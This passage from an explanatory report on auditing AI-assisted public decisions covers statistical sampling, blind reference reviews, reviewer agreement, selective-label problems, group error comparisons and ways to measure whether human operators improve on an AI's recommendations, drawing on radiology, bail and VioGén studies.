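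The weighted correction could also determine whether the office passes its own test. If the auditors need only an upper limit, their 600 reviews alone let them be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5.3%. With the correction, the limit falls to 4.9%, just inside the 5% the office tolerates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines tests that use a small human-labelled set and a larger AI-labelled one to check whether a failure rate is below a threshold. The office should choose its method before seeing the results, or someone will be tempted to use whichever calculation passes.

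The correction helps very little when errors are rare. If errors occur once in 1,000 claims and the AI reviewer is as accurate as before, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives a saving of less than 2%. The reviewer would flag about 30 of the 40 wrong decisions in a quarter, along with roughly 1,460 correct ones. A sample of 600 decisions checked by humans would usually contain at most one wrong decision, far too few to measure how many the AI reviewer misses.

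The basic correction can even give a negative error rate. If the AI reviewer flags 3.7% of all claims and 4.0% of the sample, and the humans find no errors in the sample, the estimate is −0.3%. The intervals also become untrustworthy. Accounting researchers found decades ago that intervals from related methods were unreliable at low error rates, and Wu and colleagues report that, on a dataset of rare events, their intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

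The AI reviewer is more useful for finding rare errors than for counting them. Humans who read all of its roughly 1,490 flagged claims would find about 30 of the 40 wrong decisions, while a random sample of the same size would contain one or two. This assumes that the reviewer can detect the error. If it counts payslips twice, as the first system does, it may flag none of the affected claims.

Other research from 2026 supports using AI reviewers alongside people, although much of it concerns AI "judges" that mark the answers of language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how the precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge recognises good and bad answers. An office that has measured these rates for its AI reviewer in a pilot can therefore predict whether the correction will be worthwhile. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly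 Bad Judges* (2026) includes limits on the judge's likely error rates in the calculation. This reduced the variance most when human labels were scarce, but introduced a minor bias.

Human reviews remain necessary after the first audit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) recommends continuing human sampling when the AI judge is imperfect, though it shows that sampling could fall towards zero if the judge were perfect. At the benefits office, a correction measured in January may be wrong by April if the income rules or either AI system has changed.

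### Two objections to sampling

EDPS accepts that organisations making many decisions may have to rely on samples, but it raises two objections. The first is that any audit comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened. The second is that sampling is unfair to people whose cases are not selected, since errors in their cases may go unnoticed and they have no immediate route to a remedy.

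The benefits office's numbers support both objections. Its auditors found 42 wrong decisions, which the office can correct. They estimate that about 1,540 other people received a wrong decision, but nobody knows who they are. A claimant wrongly refused in the first week of January might wait until April even if the computer picks her claim.

The unfairness is greatest where sampling is the only human review. At the benefits office, an operator handles every claim, so claimants who aren't selected have still had some human check. For an estimated 1,104 people, that check did not catch the error, and the operator accepted a wrong recommendation.

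EDPS proposes that organisations choose diverse and representative cases, so that they can detect whether the system works worse for some groups. A group that makes 1% of the claims would contribute only about six cases to a random sample of 600, so auditors would need to sample it separately.

They should also increase the sampling rate where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. If the rate changes during the quarter, the log must record the rate that applied to each claim, because the auditors will need it to calculate the weights.

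The third remedy is to use audit findings to update the system and train operators. This also offers the best chance of helping people outside the sample. Once auditors know that the system counts certain payslips twice, the office can search for every claim with that kind of payslip, including those nobody reviewed.

The EDPS wants organisations to be open about how they sample. The office could publish its strata, sample sizes and intervals but keep the selected claims secret until the decisions are final. Otherwise, operators could take extra care over only the claims they knew the auditors would reopen.

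None of the four remedies removes the delay, but the office can shorten it by drawing about 46 claims every week instead of 600 at the end of the quarter. The total workload stays the same, and the auditors can still calculate a quarterly rate. Someone wrongly refused in January could then have the decision corrected the same month, if her claim is drawn.

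## Judging whether the sampled decisions were right

The auditors found 42 wrong decisions in a sample of 600 claims and used them to estimate that 1,584 decisions were wrong in the whole quarter. Each accepted claim in the sample represents 92 decisions, so misjudging five of them would change the estimate by 460. The auditors therefore need a reliable way to reach each reference judgement.

### Written criteria and the evidence at the time

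Later events are a poor guide to whether a decision was right, partly because outcomes depend on chance, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, points out. The study adds that listing the correct choice for each case is often impractical. Benefits are one of the easier fields, because entitlement mostly depends on written rules and existing facts. It is harder to judge decisions that depend on predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, because the case file can't contain the answer.

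Even with a clear rule, such as an income limit, reviewers have to decide which month counts, how to average irregular earnings and what proof is enough. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labelling facts from judging that someone broke a rule, and criticises the assumption that factual labels can replace that judgement. Two reviewers may agree that a bank statement shows a payment from the claimant's brother but disagree about whether it counts as income. The review form should therefore record both what the reviewer found and which rule they applied to it.

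Reviewers should judge the decision on the evidence the operator had or should have requested. Suppose an operator refuses a claim in May because the payslips show too much income, and in June the claimant sends a letter proving that her job ended in April. The office should pay her, but the operator made no error if the file contained no sign of the job loss. If it contained a bank statement with no wages for April, a careful operator would have asked about it. The form could offer four findings: right, wrong on the evidence in the file, wrong because the operator didn't ask for obvious missing evidence, and impossible to tell (so that reviewers don't have to guess).

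### Hiding the recommendation and the decision

A reviewer who knows that the system recommended a refusal and that an operator agreed is likely to start from that answer and look for reasons to keep it. This is called anchoring, where people's judgements tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen.

To keep the reviewer from being influenced by the original decision or its outcome, someone outside the review team can remove the system's recommendation, the operator's decision and notes, and everything that arrived after the decision. The reviewer then records a finding with reasons before seeing what the system and the operator did, and can't change it afterward. Claims where the operator accepted the recommendation and claims where the operator overrode it should come in random order, because a reviewer who receives a stack of overrides knows that the operator and the system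 disagreed about every one.

Radiologists have tested this more thoroughly than most professions. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, had two of eight neuroradiologists at a Montreal hospital read each of 119 scans. The hospital's system removed the first report and returned the scan to the next day's ordinary work, so the second reader didn't know that anyone had read it. The researchers expected serious discrepancies in about 5% of cases, in line with earlier peer reviews, but found them in 15.1%. In these cases, one radiologist reported a relevant finding that the other omitted or contradicted.

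Guérin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which reviewers who could see the original report found major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases, compared with 12.1% for blinded reviewers. The blinded figure is imprecise (interval 4.4% to 29.4%), and the two figures come from different studies, so blinding may not account for the whole gap. But if even half of the gap is due to blinding, an office that lets its reviewers see the original decisions could miss most of its errors. This may happen because people stop searching once they have seen a satisfactory answer.

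Reviewers may also go easy on colleagues. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme, radiologists score a colleague's earlier report. On the current scale, 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 a miss that should not have happened. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, critics find the programme's discrepancy rates suspiciously low, and some blame a reluctance to criticise colleagues. The same paper says the rates may also be low because many everyday scans are normal and leave little to disagree about.

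*Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* describes a marked rise in reported discrepancies after 24 radiologists got a tool that prompted them to review randomly chosen scans and hid the original radiologist's name. The tool changed both how scans were chosen and whether reviewers saw names, so the increase can't be credited to hidden names alone, but hiding operators' names would take the benefits office almost no effort.

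### Knowing how the case ended

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly. A reviewer who knows that Lobna Hemid died will find it hard to read the officer's 35 answers as the officer did.

*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured how knowing the outcome affected reviewers' judgments in Norway's screening programme. Six radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of 231 women whose cancers had appeared between two screenings. Individual radiologists classed 19.9% of the cancers as missed when they saw the images blind, mixed with other cases, and 35.9% when they knew about the cancer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an older study with a similar result: reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when they didn't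 know about the cancer and on 75% when they did.

The informed reviewers may have seen real shadows, since knowing about a tumour can help a radiologist spot one, but their figure is a poor estimate of what a competent reader would have noticed at the time. The definition of a miss mattered even more in the Norwegian study. The miss rate was 16.8% when at least four of the six radiologists had to call the image "probably benign" or worse, but 1.3% when at least four had to call it "probably malignant" or worse. The benefits office should therefore set its threshold for an error before anyone opens a file.

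The difference can matter in court. *Unbiased Review of Digital Diagnostic Images in Practice* describes a settled lawsuit in which all four of the plaintiff's expert witnesses said a radiologist should have reported an unstable spine. Researchers later gave the same scan, mixed with five others, to 31 outside radiologists who knew nothing of the lawsuit. None of them documented any suspicion of instability.

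Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements of reasoning, where there is no image to re-examine. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored written cases that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Scores of 5 or less meant insufficient performance, so the last sentence could turn a pass into a fail. *Investigators are human too* found a similar effect among people who investigate hospital incidents, who assigned staff more responsibility when the harm was worse, although they didn't consider the worse incidents any more avoidable.

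*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on outcome bias, mentions research suggesting that senior people show less of this bias. Choosing senior reviewers may help a little, but it is easier to remove the appeal letter from the file.

Blind reviewers can't explain why an operator went wrong, because they haven't seen what the operator did. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* addressed this with a two-step review. A radiologist first reassessed the scans blind, then received the original report and the tumour's location and classified the causes of each miss. These included technical limits, failing to see the abnormality, and seeing it but misreading it. Benefits auditors can do the same if they take the error rate from the blind step and use the informed step only to look for causes.

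### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two competent reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the office needs to know how often. Suppose two of its auditors independently judge the same 200 claims. Each flags 10 decisions as wrong, but only four decisions appear on both lists.

| | Reviewer B: wrong | Reviewer B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: right | 6 | 184 | 190 |
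| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 188 claims, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 5% of claims at random would agree on most of them as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. By chance, both would flag a claim 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so pₑ is 0.905. Then:

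κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. This estimate is uncertain because only 16 claims received any flag, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.65.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer had flagged half of the claims and they had still agreed on 94%, kappa would have been 0.88. An office with few errors will often get a low kappa, so it should publish the full table as well. In this table, the error rate is 2% if only shared flags count, 5% if only one reviewer's flags count and 8% if any flag counts. If the tolerance is 5%, whether the office passes could depend on the choice of reviewer or rule.

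Instead of averaging the two reviewers' results, the auditors should have the 12 disputed claims judged by a third reviewer who doesn't know which reviewer gave which answer. The original two should then explain how they reached their answers. If one of them overlooked a payslip, the remedy is more care or more time per claim. If they read the rule on irregular earnings differently, the criteria need rewriting, and both reviewers should try the new version on claims they haven't seen. Any earlier judgements that relied on the ambiguous rule also need rechecking.

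Reviewers can disagree widely when criteria are loose, as they did in a test of RADPEER, a system for scoring radiologists' work. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) describes the test, in which 21 specialists scored 25 cases from a hospital's database of discrepancies. Kappa was 0.11, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the four scores then in use to two categories. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy. Bender and colleagues, who ran the test, concluded that the scoring system has "little worth", as quoted in Health Imaging. All the cases were disputed, which probably made agreement harder than in ordinary work. Still, if a hospital used such scores to rank its radiologists, the rankings would depend partly on who had reviewed them.

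A high kappa can also mislead. Guérin and colleagues found a kappa of 0.86 on whether a scan showed anything clinically relevant, yet the content of the two reports fully matched in only 75.6% of cases. Benefits auditors may likewise agree that a claim should succeed but disagree about the amount. And two reviewers who learned the same outdated income limit will give the same wrong answers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly distinguishes consistency that comes from expertise from consistency that may not indicate correctness. Either kind can produce a high kappa, so the office still needs the outside body's check.

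### Errors of the tool and errors of the decision

Once auditors have a reference judgement, they should compare it separately with the AI's recommendation and with the final decision. In the 12 wrong decisions where the operator accepted the tool's recommendation, both the tool and the operator were wrong. If the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", an operator who overrides the tool is wrong exactly when the tool was right. The 30 wrong overrides therefore replaced correct recommendations, and in the other 170 overrides the tool was wrong.

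Weighted as before, these counts give an error rate of about 9.6% for the tool and 4.0% for the final decisions. The final rate is lower because operators corrected some of the tool's errors, so it would be misleading for a supplier to advertise 4.0% as its product's error rate, or for a critic to say that 9.6% of claimants received a wrong decision. If operators can also grant part of a claim, both the tool and the override may be wrong, so auditors have to score each one directly.

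*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in a tool's recommendations with those in judges' decisions, using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends one or the other. When judges saw a recommendation of cash bail, they followed it only about half the time, which kept many of the tool's errors from affecting defendants. The tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges' decisions, in particular by demanding cash from people who would not have reoffended if released without it.

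### Outcomes that nobody observes

Those results were hard to obtain because a judge who demands cash bail never learns what the person would have done without it. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from people it lent to. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

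*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes how D’Amour met the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers had approved someone the AI would have refused, he could check whether the borrower repaid, but when they had refused someone the AI would have approved, there was no loan to check. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, the officers refused 50 whom the AI would have approved. If all 50 would have repaid, the AI makes 50 fewer errors on them than the officers did, and if none would have, it makes 50 more. The repayment records alone cannot narrow that range.

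The benefits office has a milder version of this problem. It may discover overpayments, but it hears about wrong refusals mainly from people who appeal. Reviewers can usually settle a refused claim from the documents, because eligibility depends on present facts. They can't do this if the system predicts a future outcome, such as whether a claimant will find work within six months without help.

A common shortcut is to assume that the unobserved cases would have turned out as the decision-maker expected. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this assumption for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. An AI trained on such records can learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes, and auditors who judge decisions against the same records will count those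 mistakes as correct.

#### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whom D'Amour credits with coining the term "selective labels", proposed a method called contraction, which uses the differences in how many people judges release. It works when cases are assigned to judges at random. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 90 fail to return to court, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 64 fail to return. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 whom an algorithm rates as riskiest. If 50 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, because random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 alike.

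This requires no guess about what detained people would have done if released. But it can't assess any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's, because nobody could see how the 100 people that judge detained would have behaved.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges as one of several strategies. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. In a simulation, its choices could have reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduced the jail population by 42.0% without more crime. These results are far more favourable to algorithms than those of the Wisconsin trial, but the tools were very different. The PSA is a simple score based on nine factors, including age and criminal history. The New York figures are also simulated, and Kleinberg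 and colleagues note that judges may have aims other than preventing crime, such as avoiding racial inequity.

Comparing decision-makers doesn't require an experiment, but it relies on people having already been treated unequally by chance. An office that learns one operator grants far more claims than another has a duty to find out why, and shouldn't preserve the difference just because the data are useful. The comparison also shows managers which operators are the most lenient, and they could misuse that information.

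#### Random approval and random inspection

The most direct remedy is to approve a random few of the cases that would otherwise be refused. A lender that approves a random one in 50 of the applicants it would have refused can use their repayments to estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes.

Whether the lottery is acceptable depends on who could be harmed. A lender can absorb some bad loans, but a borrower who can't repay may end up deeper in debt. Releasing randomly chosen defendants could endanger people who have not agreed to take part. Restricting the lottery to borderline cases makes it safer, but decision-makers then learn nothing about the cases they exclude. A public benefits office may also have no legal power to pay people who don't appear to qualify.

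Random inspection is gentler. The office could pick 100 refused claims at random and investigate them thoroughly, for example by calling employers or asking for missing documents. Doctors could offer a definitive test to a random sample of patients they wouldn't normally test, which is easy to justify for a blood test but much harder for a risky procedure. Inspections also intrude on people's privacy, so the office should explain why it is asking and tell refused claimants that the inspection can help their claim but can't hurt it.

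#### Fresh expert review

When nobody can observe an outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) did this for neurological recovery. It used ordinary accuracy measures for cases where the outcome was certain. For the uncertain cases, it relied on experts' opinions of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect but clinically meaningful guesses. Auditors should also report the two groups separately, because combining them into one accuracy figure would present guesses as observations.

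Expert review puts nobody at physical risk, but it exposes sensitive files to more readers. If a reviewer concludes that the office wrongly refused a claim, the reviewer can't just record the error, and the office must be ready to reopen the claim. The experts may also share the original decision-makers' prejudices, and their agreement would then give those prejudices undeserved authority.

### Comparing error rates between groups

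A low overall error rate can conceal a higher rate in a smaller group. Suppose 300 of the 400 accepted claims in the sample came from people who applied in the country's main language (group A) and 100 from people who needed an interpreter (group B). If the auditors found six errors in each group, the error rate would be 2% in group A and 6% in group B.

Group B's rate is three times as high, but it rests on six claims. The standard error of the four-point gap is:

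√(0.02 × 0.98 / 300 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 9 points, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one more than twice the size observed. If a third reviewer decided that two of the group B decisions marked wrong were actually right, the gap would fall by half.

A manager who reads this as "no significant difference" and closes the matter has made a mistake, because the audit was too small to settle it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 2% and 6%, auditors need, in each group:

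n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.04² ≈ 370

The 1.96 is for 95% confidence and the 0.84 is for 80% power. An ordinary random sample would need about 1,480 accepted claims to include 370 from group B. Sampling the groups separately would take half as many reviews, 740 in total. The office could also combine four quarterly samples of the present size, which would contain about 400 group B claims, but the fault might then harm people in that group for a year before anyone confirmed it.

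Auditors should count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately. If all six errors in group A were overpayments and all six in group B were refusals of people who qualified, the groups would have very different complaints even if their error rates were equal. Auditors should also choose the groups in advance, because if they make 20 comparisons, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences exist.

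Auditors can compare how often each group gets a favourable result, as New York City's bias audits of hiring tools do. This needs no reference judgements, but it can't show whether the refusals were right. Comparing errors between groups can mislead when outcomes are visible only for approved people, because the disparity among them may differ from the disparity in the whole population. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes the two and estimates the population disparity by having a model predict the missing outcomes. The estimate is only as good as those predictions, which may well be least accurate for a group that the organisation has seldom approved.

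Even a well-measured gap between groups may come from the reviewers' judgments. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises practitioners to check whether a difference between groups is real before trying to fix it, because biased labels or biased selection can produce one. Observational data alone can't reveal biased labels. If the interpreters' summaries are poor, auditors may mark correct decisions in group B as wrong, or miss errors that a fluent reader would catch. The office could have bilingual reviewers re-judge a sample from the original documents. It could also give reviewers pairs of invented files that are identical except for the applicant's language, and check whether the findings differ within each pair.

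## Measuring what the human operators contribute

Once auditors have a reference judgement for each sampled claim, they can work out whether the operators improve on the AI. Very good and very bad operators can have the same override rate, which managers often use to judge this because the software calculates it automatically.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The benefits office's auditors estimate from their sample that the AI was wrong on 3,824 of the quarter's 40,000 claims. Operators overrode 2,720 of these wrong recommendations and accepted the other 1,104. They also overrode 480 correct recommendations.

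| | Operator accepted | Operator overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 1,104 | 2,720 | 3,824 |
| AI right | 35,696 | 480 | 36,176 |
| Total | 36,800 | 3,200 | 40,000 |

Operators caught 71% of the AI's errors, and the error rate fell from 9.6% to 4.0%.

Suppose a second office uses the same system on similar claims, and the AI makes the same number of errors. Its operators also override 8% of recommendations, but they catch only 400 errors and replace 2,800 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The error rate rises to 15.6%, so this office would make fewer mistakes if its operators accepted every recommendation.

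| Measure | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Share of AI errors that operators caught | 71% | 10% |
| Share of correct recommendations that operators overrode | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 85% | 12.5% |
| Error rate of the AI alone | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Error rate of the final decisions | 4.0% | 15.6% |

Operators who overrode a random 8% of claims would catch about 8% of the AI's errors. The second office catches barely more.

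With this many AI errors and overrides, the final error rate could range from 1.6%, if every override were right, to 17.6%, if every one were wrong. When the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", operators reduce errors if more than half of their overrides are right. Auditors can check this without reopening any accepted claims. At the first office, 170 of the 200 sampled overrides were right, which implies about 2,240 fewer errors a quarter (95% interval roughly 1,900 to 2,600).

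The share of AI errors that operators catch is harder to estimate because it also depends on the errors they missed. The auditors found only 12 of those, so the estimate of 71% has an interval of about 58% to 81%. The auditors would have to review more accepted claims to narrow it.

An override rate does put an upper limit on how many errors operators caught. If the first office's operators had overridden only 400 recommendations, they could have caught at most 10% of the AI's errors, however carefully they worked. But the rate can also fall because the AI has improved. If a software update halved the AI's errors and operators stayed as careful as before, the override rate would drop from 8% to under 5%. A manager who had set a minimum override rate of 8% would then be pushing operators to override correct recommendations.

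Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" consider both how often people reject wrong advice and how often they follow correct advice. Both rates are needed because an operator can get a perfect score on the first by rejecting all advice, or on the second by accepting all of it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, can raise the same problem when they ask a person to approve each step. A user who approves 98 of 100 proposed actions may have read all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and its action, and auditors should likewise judge the action itself. They should also count harmless steps, such as opening a file, separately from irreversible ones, so that hundreds of easy approvals don't hide a reckless one.

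### VioGén's 95%

Spanish police reportedly accept 95% of VioGén scores, which is probably the best-known figure of this kind. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took it from a 2014 study, and officials gave The New York Times the same figure ten years after that study. Either the rate had hardly changed or they were still relying on the old data. The figure also concerns a system that Spain has since replaced. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) describes a redesigned platform, VioGén 2, and a new police protocol, and a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues dates the launch to January 2025.

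In the old version, officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the 95% may include many cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but had to leave it unchanged. Officers could correct the system when it underestimated the danger, but they added an error when they wrongly raised a score.

Officers also filled in the 35 answers from which VioGén calculated the score. An officer who expected a higher score could probably have obtained it by marking another risk factor as present, and nobody would have counted this as an override. An officer who accepted a score based on a wrong answer was confirming the mistake. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and over 80% reported problems with the questionnaire. Some found the questions ambiguous, and many had to answer them in shock, straight after an attack. Eticas found these women through a survivors'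 network, so they may not be typical, but their accounts are a good reason to audit the answers as well as the scores.

Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their judgement to it. This may be true, and Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload. To find out whether officers were deferring to the system or the scores were adequate, auditors would need reference judgements for a sample of the scores that officers raised and a sample of those they left unchanged.

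Without the ministry's data, Eticas had to use public records of killings, including 126 cases from 2009 to 2019 in which the woman had previously reported her partner. It could search these records for women who had received no police protection, but not for cases in which an officer had rightly raised a score and the woman survived.

The ministry has figures on repeat harm. According to the Times, about 8% of women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. Comparing these women with those whose scores officers had raised could be misleading, because a higher score brought more police protection, which may have prevented an attack. A correct decision to raise the score could then look unnecessary afterwards. A blind expert review of the original files would be a fairer test of the officers' decisions.

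### Recruiters who check only the promising candidates

Even the share of AI errors that people catch can mislead if it combines wrongly high scores with wrongly low ones. In the ICO's 2026 recruitment findings, for example, managers read high-scoring applications but approved the rejection of low-scoring ones without properly reviewing them. The employers' written procedures generally looked sound, since they required managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand. In the ICO's case study, the manager was even instructed in training to review every score. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

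Suppose a tool marks 200 of 1,000 applicants "green" and 800 "red". It recommends 40 unsuitable people and rejects 40 suitable ones. The managers read the green applications carefully and turn down 36 of the 40 unsuitable candidates, then confirm all the rejections. They have caught 45% of the tool's errors, reducing the total from 80 to 44. That includes 90% of the errors that would have cost the employer money, but none of the errors that denied suitable applicants a job.

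Auditors should therefore fill in a separate two-by-two table for each kind of recommendation. For the rejections, they have to reread the applications, since nobody will see how those applicants would have done the job. The ICO accepts that a recruiter is meaningfully involved if they go through every score, profile and set of responses and weigh them with other evidence, such as CVs. A recruiter who does this at least has a chance of finding the 40 suitable people.

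Some employers have no operator to measure at this stage. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

### Recording a judgement before the output appears

When an operator accepts a wrong recommendation, the provisional view in the decision log shows whether they made the same mistake independently or had the right answer and abandoned it.

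Suppose the benefits office records provisional views for a random 400 claims and the auditors then judge all of them.

| Before the operator sees the output | Claims | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 337 | 337 | 0 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Operator wrong, AI right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 385 | 15 |

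The operators alone would have been wrong on 28 claims (7%) and the AI alone on 38 (9.5%). Together they were wrong on 15 (under 4%). Auditors who checked only the final decisions could not have established this synergy, because they would not have known how the operators would do without the AI.

*Should I follow AI-based advice?* (Schemmer et al., 2022) proposes measures of appropriate reliance for data like these. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicts it, here 28 of 35 (80%). "Relative AI reliance" is how often they give up a wrong first answer when the AI is right, here 20 of 25 (80%). The measures leave out the 337 easy claims on which everyone was right from the start, since including them would make almost any operator look good.

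The test also helps the office decide what to fix. Operators accepted ten wrong recommendations. In seven cases, they had the right answer but gave it up, which is consistent with automation bias. In the other three, they made the same mistake as the AI, so a warning about trusting it too much probably wouldn't have helped. The office might need to clarify a rule instead.

Since recording a view first can make operators more careful, the office could instead give the same claim to two operators and show the recommendation to only one of them. This test would resemble the parallel version of the four-eyes principle that EDPS describes, in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's answer. The office would pay for two decisions on every claim in the test, and differences between the two operators would make the results less precise.

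### Seeded cases

Auditors can also insert cases whose answers they already know. Airports do this with threat image projection, which displays a fictional weapon or other threat at unpredictable moments during X-ray screening. The screener should react as if it were real and immediately learns whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends such exercises to keep operators attentive when real failures are rare.

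For the benefits office, auditors might invent 50 claims, each with a wrong recommendation, and mix them into a quarter's work. If operators catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 74%, which is compatible with the 71% from the audit. To halve the interval, the auditors would need about 200 invented claims. With only 50 claims and a hundred operators, they also couldn't tell which operators are careful, because at least half would receive none.

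The result depends heavily on which errors the auditors invent. A refusal based on another person's payslip is easier to spot than one based on an incorrectly averaged income. The auditors could copy errors from earlier audits in proportion to how often they occurred, but this would leave out errors that every earlier audit missed. They should also include some correct recommendations and check how often operators override them. Otherwise, an operator who distrusts every claim would appear to perform best.

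The ICO describes a slightly different version, "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This could test whether an operator who has noticed an error will stand by their decision. For example, an operator might override a wrong refusal and then receive a false message that the system is 99% certain. If many operators gave in, better training in how to spot errors would not be enough.

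Seeded cases must never affect a real person. If auditors changed the recommendation on a genuine claim and the operator missed the change, the office would wrongly refuse the claim. Even with invented claims, the office should block payment and remove the claims from its published statistics and from any data it sends the supplier, who might otherwise retrain the AI on deliberate mistakes.

Seeding fake cases can also damage operators' trust. Operators may resent being deceived, and some may start looking for fakes when they should be deciding claims. The office should tell staff in advance that it uses seeded cases and agree not to discipline anyone for missing one. Revealing the answers immediately helps operators learn, but it may also teach them to recognise the auditors' style, so waiting until the end of the quarter gives a cleaner measurement.

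In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing users after repeated exposure to an AI system. In his own research, systems that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, but the advice is easy to follow. An office that tests new operators in their first week should test them again six months later, when the system has been right hundreds of times.

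### Showing the output at random

None of these methods directly compares operators who have the AI with operators who don't. An office can make that comparison by showing the AI's recommendation on a random half of cases and withholding it on the rest. Because the cases are split at random, the two groups should be alike apart from what the operator saw.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected cases. The software calculated a recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so the researchers could measure agreement in both groups. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and about 76% of the 948 where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore seems to have changed a few decisions, raising agreement by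 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the judge's error rate stayed the same.

Researchers can compare the error rates despite the selective labels problem. A judge makes an error by releasing someone who reoffends or by demanding cash from someone who wouldn't have. The second number equals everyone who wouldn't have reoffended minus those among them whom the judge released. Nobody knows how many people wouldn't have reoffended, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. For groups of equal size:

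change in errors = (F₁ − G₁) − (F₀ − G₀)

Here F is the number of released people who reoffended, G is the number of released people who did not, and 1 and 0 stand for cases with and without the recommendation.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Without the recommendation, judges release 750, of whom 150 reoffend and 600 don't. With it, they release 760, of whom 148 reoffend and 612 don't. The change is (148 − 612) − (150 − 600) = −14, or 14 fewer errors. Researchers can calculate this without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

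The calculation gives both kinds of error equal weight, which not everyone will accept. It also assumes that the recommendation affects arrested people only through the judge's decision. If a judge told someone that the computer had predicted they would reoffend, and the person behaved differently as a result, that would distort the comparison.

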